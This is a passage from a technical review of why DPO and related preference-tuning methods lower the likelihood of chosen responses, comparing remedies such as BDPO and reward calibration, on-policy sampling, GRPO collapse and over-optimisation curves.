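*Rethinking DPO* proves that if every step reduces the loss on a single pair, the chosen response always keeps at least $1-\lambda$ times its reference probability. The loss starts at $\log 2$, so the expression in square brackets can never become negative, and $\rho_w$ must stay above $\log(1-\lambda)$. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the chosen response's log-probability can fall by at most 0.69.

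The same argument applies to the average over a training set, because the logistic loss is convex. As long as the average loss is no higher than at the start, the average of the bracketed expression can't be negative and the average chosen log-ratio can't be below −0.69. This rules out average falls as large as the 12 or 48 log units measured under DPO. The log-ratios of individual chosen responses may still fall further, and the guarantee doesn't extend to pairs outside the training set.

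The ratio of BDPO's incentives at $\lambda = 0.5$ is $1 + e^{-\rho_l}$. It starts at 2 and rises to 8.4 when the rejected response has fallen by 2 log units, and to 149 after a fall of 5. For a pair with the gradients of the worked example, the ratio passes the upper limit of the band after a fall of only 0.85. Beyond that point, raising the chosen response would pull the rejected one back up. BDPO therefore tends to hold the rejected response near its reference level and mainly raise the chosen one. For a single pair, its only optimum is a model that always gives the chosen answer, so BDPO shares the SFT term's risk of memorisation.

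The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback. Under DPO, both responses became less likely. Under BDPO, DPO-Positive and DPO with an SFT term, the chosen responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. The SFT term pushed the probability of the chosen responses towards one and moved the model far from its reference, while BDPO and DPO-Positive kept it close. Because the models trained on so little data for so many epochs, this is useful evidence that BDPO's imitation of the chosen responses does fade, although the researchers didn't measure how much of the chosen text the models could recite.

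The main experiments used models trained on UltraFeedback and tested on IFEval. The GSM8K test used the smaller model, trained on a reasoning dataset.

| Training | IFEval, Qwen2.5-0.5B | IFEval, Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K, Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| BDPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

BDPO scored highest in all three columns, 0.7 to 0.9 points ahead of the next method. IFEval has only 541 prompts, which gives each score a standard error of nearly 2 points, and the researchers ran each configuration once, so BDPO's lead over the other remedies is too small to rely on. Its lead over DPO is less likely to be luck, because BDPO also beat DPO at every value of $\lambda$ the researchers tried on the smaller model.

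### Adjusting the ratio during training

All these methods set the ratio by a formula that takes no account of the gradients, although the gradients determine which ratio is needed. The reward calibration method of Chen and colleagues measures them during training and moves the ratio to the middle of the band. The target is $r^* = |s_l|/|s_w|$. If the original loss gives a ratio of $r$, the method multiplies the chosen incentive by $a$ and divides the rejected incentive by $a$, where

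$$a = \sqrt{r^*/r}$$

To do this without changing the loss function, it replaces each log-probability $z$ with a calibrated version:

$$z_w^{\text{rc}} = a\,z_w + (1-a)\,\mathrm{sg}(z_w), \qquad z_l^{\text{rc}} = \frac{z_l}{a} + \Big(1-\frac{1}{a}\Big)\,\mathrm{sg}(z_l)$$

The stop-gradient operator, sg, leaves a number unchanged but makes training treat it as a constant. The calibrated values therefore equal the original ones, and only their gradients differ.

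For DPO in the worked example, the target is 2 and $a$ is 1.41. The incentives for the chosen and rejected responses change from 1 and 1 to 1.41 and 0.71, and the responses' rates of change go from −0.2 and −2.8 to +0.57 and −1.13. At the target, $d_w|s_w|$ equals $d_l|s_l|$, so the two pushes have the same length in parameter space and the response with the longer gradient no longer dominates the update.

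Measuring full gradients for both responses would take a lot of computation, so the method uses only the gradients of the output layer, or of the last trainable adapter when the rest of the model is frozen. On Mistral-7B, the resulting band closely matched the band computed from all trainable parameters. The method also smooths the measurements over many steps because single batches are noisy, so the target reflects recent pairs and may be wrong for any particular one. Calibration added about 3% to training time on Mistral-7B and 18% on the much smaller Pythia-410M, whose parameters were all trainable.

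Without calibration, the ratio often fell below the band with DPO and IPO on the Pythia models, and both responses lost probability. With CPO, the ratio drifted towards or above the upper limit, and both responses gained probability. With calibration, the likelihoods moved largely as intended. The ratio stayed inside the band for more of the training, and the chosen response more often kept its probability while the rejected one lost it. On Mistral-7B, both still fell during some intervals.

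Chen and colleagues then tested the models on standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The table gives each model's average score after training on UltraFeedback, without and with calibration. The averages cover four tests for Pythia and six for the other models.

| Objective | Pythia-2.8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.91 → 28.77 | 24.26 → 36.44 | 44.80 → 45.28 |
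| SimPO | 26.54 → 28.84 | 36.36 → 36.37 | 45.52 → 45.78 |
| CPO | 29.17 → 29.53 | 35.86 → 36.25 | 45.30 → 45.31 |
| DIL-BCE | 28.30 → 28.72 | 36.39 → 36.34 | 43.72 → 45.05 |
| DDRO | 29.63 → 28.28 | 16.53 → 36.34 | 45.25 → 45.20 |

The unusually large gain of 12.18 points for DPO on Mistral-7B is probably weak evidence about the effect of calibration. Without calibration, the DPO model scored 22.70 on ARC's four-option science questions and 11.66 on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with up to ten options. Guessing would do about as well. The uncalibrated DDRO model had exactly the same scores on these two tests and a third, which suggests that both models were giving the same useless output. Yet the DPO model also solved 37.60% of GSM8K's problems, as many as the models that performed normally. A collapsed model could hardly do that, so a fault in the evaluation or a mix-up between saved models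 seems at least as likely as a failure of DPO.

A longer run gave a similar result, with DPO averaging 36.84 without calibration and 36.93 with it after two epochs. The paper also lists a baseline score of 36.13, apparently for the model before preference tuning. Calibrated DPO gained 0.31 points over that baseline in one epoch, and calibration raised SimPO's score by 0.01. The learning rate may explain why so little changed. Mistral-7B trained at $3 \times 10^{-7}$, which is very low for a method that updates only small adapters, and Pythia-2.8B trained at more than 300 times that rate.

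Pythia-2.8B is therefore the better test. Calibration raised the average there for eight of nine objectives, with the largest gains for those that had started lowest. The nine averages ranged from 26.54 to 29.63 without calibration and from 28.28 to 29.53 with it. This supports the idea that much of the difference between objectives comes from the ratio of their incentives. On AlpacaEval 2, with DeepSeek V3.2 as the judge, the calibrated DPO model had a win rate of 70.56% against the uncalibrated one. For DIL-BCE, which stayed inside the band even without calibration, the win rate was 51.43%, close to a tie.

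However, an objective could score well without staying inside the band. DDRO without calibration had the highest average on Pythia-2.8B, although its ratio was visibly outside the band, and calibration lowered its average by 1.35 points. CPO, which tended to make both responses more likely, had the second-highest average among the uncalibrated objectives.

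## Whether sampling responses from the model itself removes the problem

The squeezing and overlap explanations imply different effects for on-policy pairs. If squeezing lowers the probability of the chosen response, on-policy pairs should help, because a model usually gives its own samples a fairly high probability. But if overlap is the cause, they should do harm whenever the two responses resemble each other, as two samples from one model often do.

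*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a common compromise, in which developers generate one batch of on-policy pairs before training and mix it with off-policy data. Training makes the rejected responses in that batch unlikely, so squeezing could still occur later unless developers draw fresh samples at every step.

### Comparisons of on-policy and off-policy pairs

Tajwar and colleagues tested an on-policy version of DPO that samples several responses per prompt from the current model, ranks them with a reward model and trains on the resulting pairs. In synthetic tasks that rewarded a particular response length, this version learned faster than ordinary DPO and reached a better result when the starting model rarely produced that length. When the best length was already common, all the methods did about equally well.

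Their log-probabilities are less encouraging. In the toy problem, both responses in each pair came from the reference model, yet the chosen responses still became less likely as the number of prompts grew. Pythia-1.4B may also have generated the AlpacaFarm pairs, as it did in their other experiments on that dataset. If so, the log-probabilities of chosen responses fell on AlpacaFarm's on-policy pairs and rose on UltraFeedback's off-policy pairs. This is the opposite of what squeezing would produce, though the two runs also differed in model size.

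Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the two sources of responses more systematically in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*. They trained three models for two rounds, using either UltraFeedback's existing responses or the model's own in each round. The same preference model, PairRM, labelled all the pairs. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training rounds | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B-SFT | Phi-2 |
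|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Off-policy | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| On-policy | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Off-policy, then off-policy | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Off-policy, then on-policy | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| On-policy, then off-policy | 36.4% | about 22% | 5.7% |
| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5% | about 19% | 5.6% |

Llama-3 did better with on-policy pairs than with off-policy pairs in every round. Zephyr did worse with on-policy pairs at first, but much better with them after a round of off-policy training. Phi-2 did slightly worse with them throughout, but the differences are small and its win rates have standard errors of about 0.8 percentage points.

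Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing training into two stages. A model first needs varied responses to learn what people prefer, then good responses to refine what it has learned. The Zephyr result also fits the overlap view, in which the problem comes from something close to low variety among a model's own samples. A simpler explanation is that both samples from a weak model may be poor, and a preference between two poor answers teaches it little. We can't tell from win rates which explanation is right.

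On-policy sampling can also help for reasons unrelated to displacement. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain this benefit by coverage, which measures how well the sampled responses reveal the differences that matter under the ideal model $\pi^*$. Let $V(\pi)$ be the covariance matrix of the features of responses generated by $\pi$. The coverage coefficient $C$ is the smallest number for which $V(\pi^*) \preceq C\,V(\pi)$, so a large $C$ means that sampling from $\pi$ rarely shows those differences.

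In one theoretical analysis, a learner restricted to samples from the starting model needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, while on-policy DPO needs on the order of $C \ln(1/\varepsilon)$. For an error of 0.01, ignoring other constants, that is $10{,}000\,C$ comparisons versus $4.6\,C$. A large enough first batch brings the model closer to the ideal one, so its next samples are more informative, and the advantage grows with each round. On-policy DPO also beat the off-policy version in the same paper's experiments and improved steadily from round to round.

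The theorem assumes fixed features and an exact solution to each round's DPO problem within a bounded set of parameters. It therefore describes how much information the data provide, but not whether chosen responses lose probability during training. Kim and colleagues also construct a sampler that picks informative responses before training and needs only two rounds. Much of the benefit evidently comes from informative comparisons, and sampling from the model itself is one way to get them.

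### When a response gains probability

A theorem in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* gives a simple rule for the effect of a DPO step. Let $W(y)$ be the true chance that response $y$ beats an opponent from the pairs in which it appears. Let $W_\theta(y)$ be the chance implied by the model, the average of $\sigma(\beta[\rho(y)-\rho(y')])$ over the same opponents $y'$. For a small step,

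$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;\propto\; q(y)\,\big[W(y) - W_\theta(y)\big]\,|s_y|^2$$

where $q(y)$ is how often $y$ appears in the data and $s_y$ is the gradient of its log-probability. A response gains probability if its true win rate exceeds the implied one, and loses probability if it falls short.

At the start of training, every log-ratio is zero, so every implied win rate is 50%. A response with a reward of 0.5 gains probability against opponents with a reward of 0, which it beats about 62% of the time, and loses probability against opponents with a reward of 1, which it beats only about 38% of the time. With on-policy sampling, the opponents are the model's own typical answers, so a response gains probability if it is better than what the model usually writes. Off-policy data may never include those answers, and the theorem implies that training then leaves them alone.

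But the rule covers only the direct effect of an update. If the dataset is a single pair, the chosen response has an observed win rate of 100%, which is always above the implied rate, so under the rule it could never lose probability, yet it did in the one-token tests by Razin and colleagues. The proof multiplies each response's push by its own squared gradient. It omits the inner products with other responses' gradients, which cause entanglement, and even the effect of probabilities having to sum to one. In the three-response example, $c$ appeared in no pair, yet its probability fell from 0.10 to 0.07. The theorem is therefore a good argument for sampling from the model, but it can't settle a dispute about side effects.

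Similar on-policy pairs may cause trouble partly because each pair is usually judged only once. If two responses are almost equally good, each has a true win rate near 50%, and with many judgements per pair, DPO's early updates would nearly cancel. With a single judgement, the observed win rate is 100% for the chosen response, and DPO pushes the two apart at full strength.

The same paper tested repeated DPO on the chat model Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT. In each round, the current model wrote 16 responses per prompt, and a reward model compared these with the original chosen response and picked the best as the new chosen response. After two rounds, the model beat ordinary DPO on 58.6% of prompts, but the judge was the same reward model that had selected the training responses. Accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.6% on IFEval, which tests instruction following, and from 80.5% to 77.0% on GSM8K. The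 paper finds no consistent evidence that the model was exploiting flaws in the reward, but the IFEval drop is a plausible sign of over-optimisation.

### What repeated rounds converge to

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, studied the effect of sampling on the best possible model. They mainly analysed IPO, whose optimum has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\; e^{W_\mu(y)/\beta}$$

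Here $W_\mu(y)$ is the average win rate of $y$ against responses drawn from the sampling distribution $\mu$. IPO's optimum depends on $\mu$, unlike that of some other objectives when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. For any fixed $\mu$, there are preferences under which a response beats every other response but IPO doesn't rank it first.

Suppose a prompt has 100 possible responses, of which two are good. The first good response beats the second 70% of the time, and both beat each of the 98 bad ones 99% of the time. If $\mu$ is uniform, nearly every opponent is bad, so the average win rates of the two good responses differ by only 0.004. At $\beta = 0.1$, IPO then makes the first 1.04 times as likely as the second, assuming they were equally likely before tuning. If $\mu$ contains only the two good responses, as it nearly would for a well-trained model sampling from itself, the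 gap is 0.2 and the ratio is 7.4. On-policy sampling therefore helps the model distinguish between good responses, but it also makes the model's output less varied.

This concentration can build up over several rounds. In the analysis, a fraction $\lambda$ of the samples comes from the current model and the rest from a fixed source. The reference model for the next round is proportional to $\pi_t^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\alpha}$, a mixture of the current model and the original reference. At $\alpha = 1$, the current model replaces the reference every round.

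If people's preferences rank the responses consistently, setting $\alpha = 1$ eventually puts all the probability on the top response. For smaller $\alpha$ the other responses keep some probability, but the concentration becomes more extreme as $\lambda/(\beta(1-\alpha))$ grows. If preferences go in a circle, like rock, paper and scissors, the model may never settle. When each of three responses beats the next with probability $\frac{1}{2} + a$, the balanced solution is unstable if

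$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2} > 1$$

With 70% win rates, fully on-policy sampling and $\beta = 0.1$, the left side is at least 1.33, so the probabilities oscillate even with a fixed reference. If half the samples come from a fixed source instead, the second term falls to 0.33 and the balanced solution is stable for any $\alpha$ below about 0.8.

To see whether such preferences occur in practice, Chen, He and colleagues used ratings from HelpSteer, a dataset of human feedback, to build win-rate tables for sets of four responses. Of the tables they kept, 4,924 had a consistent ranking and 118 had cycles. Simulated training on these tables concentrated or oscillated as the theory predicts. The cycles are partly artificial, because the researchers compared each pair on a randomly chosen quality, such as helpfulness.

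These simulations update four probabilities directly, without a language model or shared parameters. They show that concentration after several on-policy rounds isn't evidence of squeezing. The model may be approaching the optimum of its objective, in which case damping the push on unlikely responses would not restore the lost variety.

### The same fall in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a stricter test because it usually trains on recent samples from the model. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training reasoning models, generates a group of answers to each question and gives each answer a reward. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight answers are correct,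 each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58.

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, found that correct answers can lose probability even when the model generated them itself. They took questions that the model had answered both rightly and wrongly, applied one GRPO update to a fresh copy of the model for each question, and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answers. With a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on competition mathematics, correct answers became less likely for a considerable share of questions. With two Qwen models, correct answers barely gained probability for many questions. They call a fall or a negligible gain "lazy likelihood displacement".

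When the researchers removed the push against wrong answers, the gains were much larger, often several times as large. The wrong answers to the most affected questions were often nearly correct, or had the right result in the wrong format. For two of the models, the researchers also ranked questions by a similarity score that extends CHES to groups of answers. On 47 questions with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, six of the ten highest-scoring questions were among the ten with the smallest gains, compared with about two expected by chance.

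This is strong evidence that on-policy sampling doesn't remove the problem. Each test used new samples and a single update, so training had not already made the wrong answers unlikely. Ren and Sutherland, who proposed the squeezing account, co-wrote the paper and point out that the fall occurs in GRPO even though it samples online. Squeezing may still contribute, because a long answer can contain a few improbable tokens even when the model wrote it. The similarity score also weights each pair of tokens by the model's prediction errors, so it measures more than similarity.

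Removing the push against wrong answers entirely lowered the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on five mathematics tests from 41.1% to 39.8%. The paper's remedy weakens the push only on tokens whose representations resemble those in correct answers. This raised the average from 41.1% to 41.9%, and raised that of Qwen2.5-3B from 33.9% to 36.3%. The gain for Qwen2.5-3B is less impressive than it looks, because it comes mainly from about five extra problems on AMC and one on AIME24. The model did worse on two of the larger tests.

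The fall in the likelihood of correct responses can be more severe when a model uses tools. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained Qwen2.5 models to answer questions with a search engine. In one run, this likelihood stagnated, then declined from about step 60 to step 120 while the reward was still rising. The likelihood then dropped sharply, the gradients exploded and training collapsed. In single-update tests on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, correct responses became less likely for more than half the questions by steps 120 to 140.

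The reason may be that many wrong responses start with a useful search. By step 140, about 60% of them opened with one that retrieved the same documents as a correct response. GRPO penalises the whole response for its wrong final answer, so it also lowers the probability of that search. In addition, search results are text the model did not write, and the model gives lower probabilities to what it writes after them. Under the paper's theorem, correct responses can lose probability when wrong ones are both similar to them and unlikely, which combines the two explanations.

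To prevent the collapse, the researchers penalised drops in the likelihood of responses that scored at least the group average. The penalty applies only when a whole step, such as a search query, becomes less likely, and then only to the tokens that caused the drop. With a coefficient of 0.2, training of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct remained stable, whereas ordinary GRPO collapsed at around step 200. Average accuracy on seven question-answering tests was 44.1%, compared with 33.6% for the best previously published GRPO checkpoint.

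The penalty's success suggests that the loss of likelihood helps cause the collapse. But the penalty also limits how far each update can move the model, which might stabilise training for other reasons. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method, also trains on the model's own samples but is comparatively stable on such tasks, so the form of the update matters as well as the source of the responses.

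### Varying similarity and likelihood independently

Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, which used on-policy pairs, and the GRPO tests both favour the overlap view, but neither varied how similar the responses were while holding their likelihood fixed. Comparing on-policy with off-policy data changes similarity and likelihood together, along with the quality of the answers.

A better experiment would use the same prompts and chosen responses in four groups and vary only the rejected response.

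| Rejected response | Squeezing predicts | Overlap predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Likely and similar to the chosen one | Little change | Chosen response falls |
| Likely and different | Little change | Little fall, or a rise |
| Unlikely and similar | Chosen response falls | Chosen response falls |
| Unlikely and different | Chosen response falls | Little fall, or a rise |

The results in the first and last rows would distinguish between the explanations. For the first two groups, researchers could sample perhaps 64 responses per prompt and pick those whose gradients have the highest and lowest cosine similarity to the chosen response's gradient. For the other two, a second model could rewrite these responses in unusual wording, and the researchers would keep only rewrites that were much less likely than the originals but had nearly the same cosine similarity. The four groups should also match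 in length and quality, since a longer rejected response can have a larger gradient and a worse one gives a clearer training signal.

Training should be short or use fresh pairs every few steps, because rejected responses that start out likely under the model soon become unlikely. Researchers would also need to track the model's most likely tokens and a set of unrelated responses, because squeezing could appear there before it affects the chosen response.

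The results might also support both views. An unlikely rejected response tends to have a longer gradient, so for the same cosine between the two responses' gradients, training against it lowers the chosen response's probability more. If that probability fell only when the rejected response was both unlikely and similar to the chosen one, either fresh sampling or filtering out similar pairs would be enough to prevent the drop.

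## Whether a less likely chosen response means a worse model

Most of the remedies described so far are designed to keep the chosen response's probability from falling, on the assumption that this harms the model. Other researchers consider the fall mostly harmless, and some believe that part of it improves the model.

A long response with a log-probability of −100 has a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-44}$, so a model would almost certainly never write it, even if training raised the log-probability to −60. Raising or lowering the probability of such a response therefore affects what users see only if it comes with changes in other responses. But a one-word answer or a stock refusal can have a large share of the probability, and losing that share changes the model's behaviour immediately.

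### The case for treating the fall as damage

The clearest evidence of harm is still the refusal experiment, in which DPO more than halved Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate. *Rethinking DPO* makes a more general case with a toy task of four prompts, each with four responses. Two of the four responses appear in no preference pair, and the paper warns that both DPO and DPO-Positive can make such responses more likely. It calls them out-of-distribution and counts any gain in their probability as a fault. But the term means only that the dataset lacks the response, which is also true of nearly every good answer to a real prompt. The toy task can therefore show that probability moves from the pair to other responses, but not that the model gets worse.

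Mouiche and Bahi describe a further problem in Pythia-410M, which they call valley collapse, where text that was already unlikely loses a disproportionate amount of probability. The squeezing they describe is more worrying, because it makes some text more probable and a model will often write that text.

Preventing the fall in the chosen response's likelihood doesn't reliably improve results, which suggests that the fall isn't the main cause of poor ones. It often helps on mathematics, as Iterative RPO's SFT term did on GSM8K. Elsewhere, results are mixed. Reward calibration brought uneven gains, and DPO-Shift made chosen responses far more likely but reduced the margin between chosen and rejected responses.

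### Why a better model can still lower the average

A simple identity supports the view that some of the fall is harmless. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, start from the usual practice of running SFT on the chosen responses before DPO. The reference model then writes text much like the chosen responses, so one can treat those responses as samples from it. Their average log-ratio is

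$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so the average falls whenever training changes the model's probabilities, for better or worse.

Suppose that 90% of the chosen responses are accurate and 10% are careless, and that the reference model writes the two kinds in the same proportions. Training then raises the share of accurate responses to 99%, without changing the relative probabilities within either kind. Each accurate response gains 0.10 in log-probability and each careless one loses 2.30. The average log-probability of the chosen responses falls by 0.14, although the model has improved.

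Rafailov and colleagues found on held-out data that win rates first rose as the chosen responses became less likely, then declined. They conclude that falling likelihoods need not be a problem and are even necessary for improvement. But the necessity follows from the identity, which would hold equally for a model that was getting worse, so it doesn't show that the fall itself improves the model.

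The identity also depends on where the pairs come from. If the chosen response is the better of two samples from the reference model, it isn't a typical sample, and a model that learned the preference could make such responses more likely on average. The refusal experiment used pairs of this kind, so the identity can't explain the large average falls in the likelihood of chosen responses there.

For a drop in the chosen responses' probability to be harmless, the lost probability must also go to answers that are just as good. In Ren and Sutherland's runs, rephrasings of the chosen responses lost probability too. But each rephrasing is also just one of an enormous number of possible texts, so the probability could still have gone to other good answers, and we can learn little about whether it did by tracking any fixed set of texts.

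### Chosen likelihood and win rate

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, compared likelihood with output quality across many training runs. They trained Cohere's 7- and 35-billion-parameter Command R models on UltraFeedback and on a private dataset of more than 100,000 pairs. They tried six settings each of DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, which stops increasing a pair's margin once it reaches a threshold. They then used a private reward model to compare the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo and other models.

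The best models often gave chosen responses an intermediate likelihood. Neither the highest likelihood for chosen responses nor the widest gap between chosen and rejected responses produced the best model. On UltraFeedback, a quadratic curve fitted to win probability against chosen likelihood had 24% less error than a straight line for the 7B model and 26% less for the 35B model. With dozens of checkpoints, the quadratic's extra parameter alone would reduce the error by only about 1%. Answer length doesn't seem to explain the pattern, since its correlation with chosen likelihood was −0.11 for the 7B model and 0.20 for the 35B model, neither statistically significant.

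The effect of likelihood also depended on the task. Runs with lower chosen likelihoods produced more varied wording across answers. Shi and colleagues credit this variety for better results on open-ended prompts, up to a point. Runs with higher chosen likelihoods did better on two tests of factual recall, NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA. Developers tuning for conversation could therefore disagree with those tuning for factual questions about whether a fall in chosen likelihood is harmful.

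These are correlations across runs that differed in several ways. A lower $\beta$ lets a model move further from its reference in every respect, not only in chosen likelihood. Shi and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of chosen likelihood by adding an SFT term to DPO, with four coefficients at each of three values of $\beta$. Where the term barely changed the likelihood of chosen responses, win probability also barely changed. This is consistent with the term affecting win probability through likelihood, but a term too weak to change the likelihood may also have been too weak to change anything else.

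### The entropy account

Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, offer a reason why a fall might be useful. They think of preference tuning as adding information to the reference model, and represent that information as a distribution over responses:

$$q(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\sum_{y'} \pi_\theta(y')/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}$$

Responses that gained the most probability in relative terms have the highest $q$. The entropy of $q$ measures how evenly it spreads over responses. Won and colleagues argue that training flattens the model's predictions if this entropy is higher than the reference model's and sharpens them if it is lower.

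They expect training to flatten the model's distribution when a task has many criteria, as general instruction following does. Chosen responses usually lie near the peaks of the reference distribution, so flattening makes them less likely. On this account, the drop in their likelihood is part of learning the task. They expect preferences based on factual correctness to sharpen the distribution instead.

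Their measurements agree with the prediction. On UltraFeedback, the estimated entropy of the preference information was between 464 and 696 nats (units of entropy based on natural logarithms), depending on $\beta$, compared with 375 for the reference model. On Magpie-Pro, a dataset generated by language models, the estimate was between 694 and 882, compared with 418. Chosen responses became less likely during DPO on both datasets.

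However, comparing the two entropies is a poor test of whether a model's distribution has become flatter. For example, a reference model might give three responses probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, for an entropy of 0.90.

| Trained model | Its probabilities | Distribution $q$ | Entropy of $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 |
| Sharper | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.57, 0.21, 0.21 | 0.98 |
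| Flatter | 0.45, 0.35, 0.20 | 0.19, 0.30, 0.51 | 1.02 |

All three entropies are above 0.90, even for the sharper model. The unchanged model has the highest, because its probability ratios are the same everywhere. A modest change from training could therefore be enough to produce high estimates on real data. Won and colleagues argue qualitatively for the link between entropy and flattening and do not claim to prove it.

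Their second experiment is more useful because it changes the training. They built DPO-PG, a variant of DPO that adjusts the gradient to make chosen responses more likely while keeping the probability of rejected ones level or lowering it. They trained Mistral-7B with DPO at four values of $\beta$, and with DPO-PG, on Magpie-Pro and a related dataset, Magpie-G27. Arena-Hard and WildBench both test instruction following.

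| Training data and test | DPO, range over four values of $\beta$ | DPO-PG |
|---|---|---|
| Magpie-Pro, Arena-Hard win rate | 18.5–23.4% | 19.6% |
| Magpie-Pro, WildBench rating | 1141.7–1146.9 | 1130.1 |
| Magpie-G27, Arena-Hard win rate | 25.4–30.0% | 24.0% |
| Magpie-G27, WildBench rating | 1136.9–1148.7 | 1130.1 |

DPO-PG had a lower WildBench rating than every DPO run, and also a lower Arena-Hard score on Magpie-G27. It did better than DPO on a combined measure of eight question-answering benchmarks, but that measure uses rank order, so it doesn't show the size of the gap. Shi and colleagues found the same split between open-ended and factual tasks with different models and data, which gives some confidence in the result.

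The entropy explanation has less support. Among the DPO runs on Magpie-G27, the run with by far the highest estimated entropy (651 nats) scored lowest on both tests. A simpler explanation for the split is that raising the likelihood of the chosen responses makes the model copy them, which may help with facts but limits it in open-ended writing.

### Removing one side of the loss

If likelihood is only a symptom, one can instead ask what each half of the DPO update contributes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?*, separate the push that raises the chosen response, which they call positive learning, from the push that lowers the rejected one, which they call negative learning. They trained Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B with SFT and then with DPO on UltraFeedback. They collected the finished model's answers to prompts from another dataset,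 then went back through the training checkpoints and computed

$$\delta = \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{end}} \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{part}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}$ is the SFT loss on those final answers and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{part}}$ is the positive or the negative half of the DPO loss. If $\delta$ is positive, a small step on that half makes the final answers more likely.

Early in training, raising the likelihood of chosen responses (positive learning) moved the models towards the answers they gave at the end of training, while lowering the likelihood of rejected responses (negative learning) moved them away. Later in training, these effects reversed. The same reversal appeared when Qwen3-1.7B trained on fresh pairs of its own responses, so off-policy data can't be the only cause. On prompts like those in the training data, however, positive learning accounted for most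 of the movement towards the final answers.

Moving away from the final answers isn't necessarily harmful, since those answers may not be the best possible ones. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing either positive or negative learning while its $\delta$ was negative. They trained one set of models without negative learning from the start, up to step 3,000 for Pythia and step 120 for Qwen. They trained another set normally until step 6,000 for Pythia and step 180 for Qwen, then without positive learning. GPT-5.5 compared the models' answers with those of the SFT models, and both removals lowered the win rate. Wang and colleagues suggest that positive and negative learning restrain each other, as a regulariser would.

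They then tried a gradual handover, with weights that start at purely positive learning and move towards purely negative learning:

$$\mathcal{L} = 2(1-\lambda_t)\,\mathcal{L}^{+} + 2\lambda_t\,\mathcal{L}^{-}$$

For Qwen3-1.7B, the selected schedule kept $\lambda_t$ at 0 until step 100 and raised it to 1 by step 200. Alternative schedules reached win rates of 83.6% to 87.9% on the same model, against 72.1% for DPO. On Llama3-8B they reached 69.5% to 77.5%, against 67.1% for DPO.

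This result is compatible with the removal experiment if negative learning is necessary but can come late. The best schedule for Qwen omits negative learning for the first 100 steps and then adds it, whereas the removal experiment evaluated models that had not yet had any. In effect, the schedule adds more SFT on the chosen responses and then suppresses the rejected ones.

The selected schedule drops positive learning at step 200, which is harder to reconcile with the removal experiment, where dropping it at step 180 lowered Qwen's win rate. The gradual change may prevent the harm, or Wang and colleagues may have selected a checkpoint from before the harm appeared, since they chose checkpoints by win rate on held-out prompts.

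When a training phase only suppresses rejected responses, nothing in it keeps the chosen response likely. If these gains in win rate are real, they are strong evidence that a fall in the chosen response's likelihood does not always mean a worse model. But the win rates are not corrected for length, and DPO often makes answers longer, so a length-corrected comparison is needed before drawing that conclusion.

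### Over-optimisation curves and early stopping

Even if some fall in the chosen response's likelihood is useful, too much training makes the output worse. Rafailov and colleagues measured this decline in 2024 by training Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC (which has a hinge loss), each at seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

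As the models moved further from their reference, win rates rose and then fell. With the loosest constraints, most runs peaked after only a quarter of the first epoch. The 1B model deteriorated almost at once, while the 6.9B model showed little or no decline under IPO. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, the win rates followed a formula that earlier researchers had fitted to RLHF:

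$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the data. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and returns to zero at $e$ times that distance. A model whose KL divergence is about 7.4 times that of the best model has therefore lost everything it gained.

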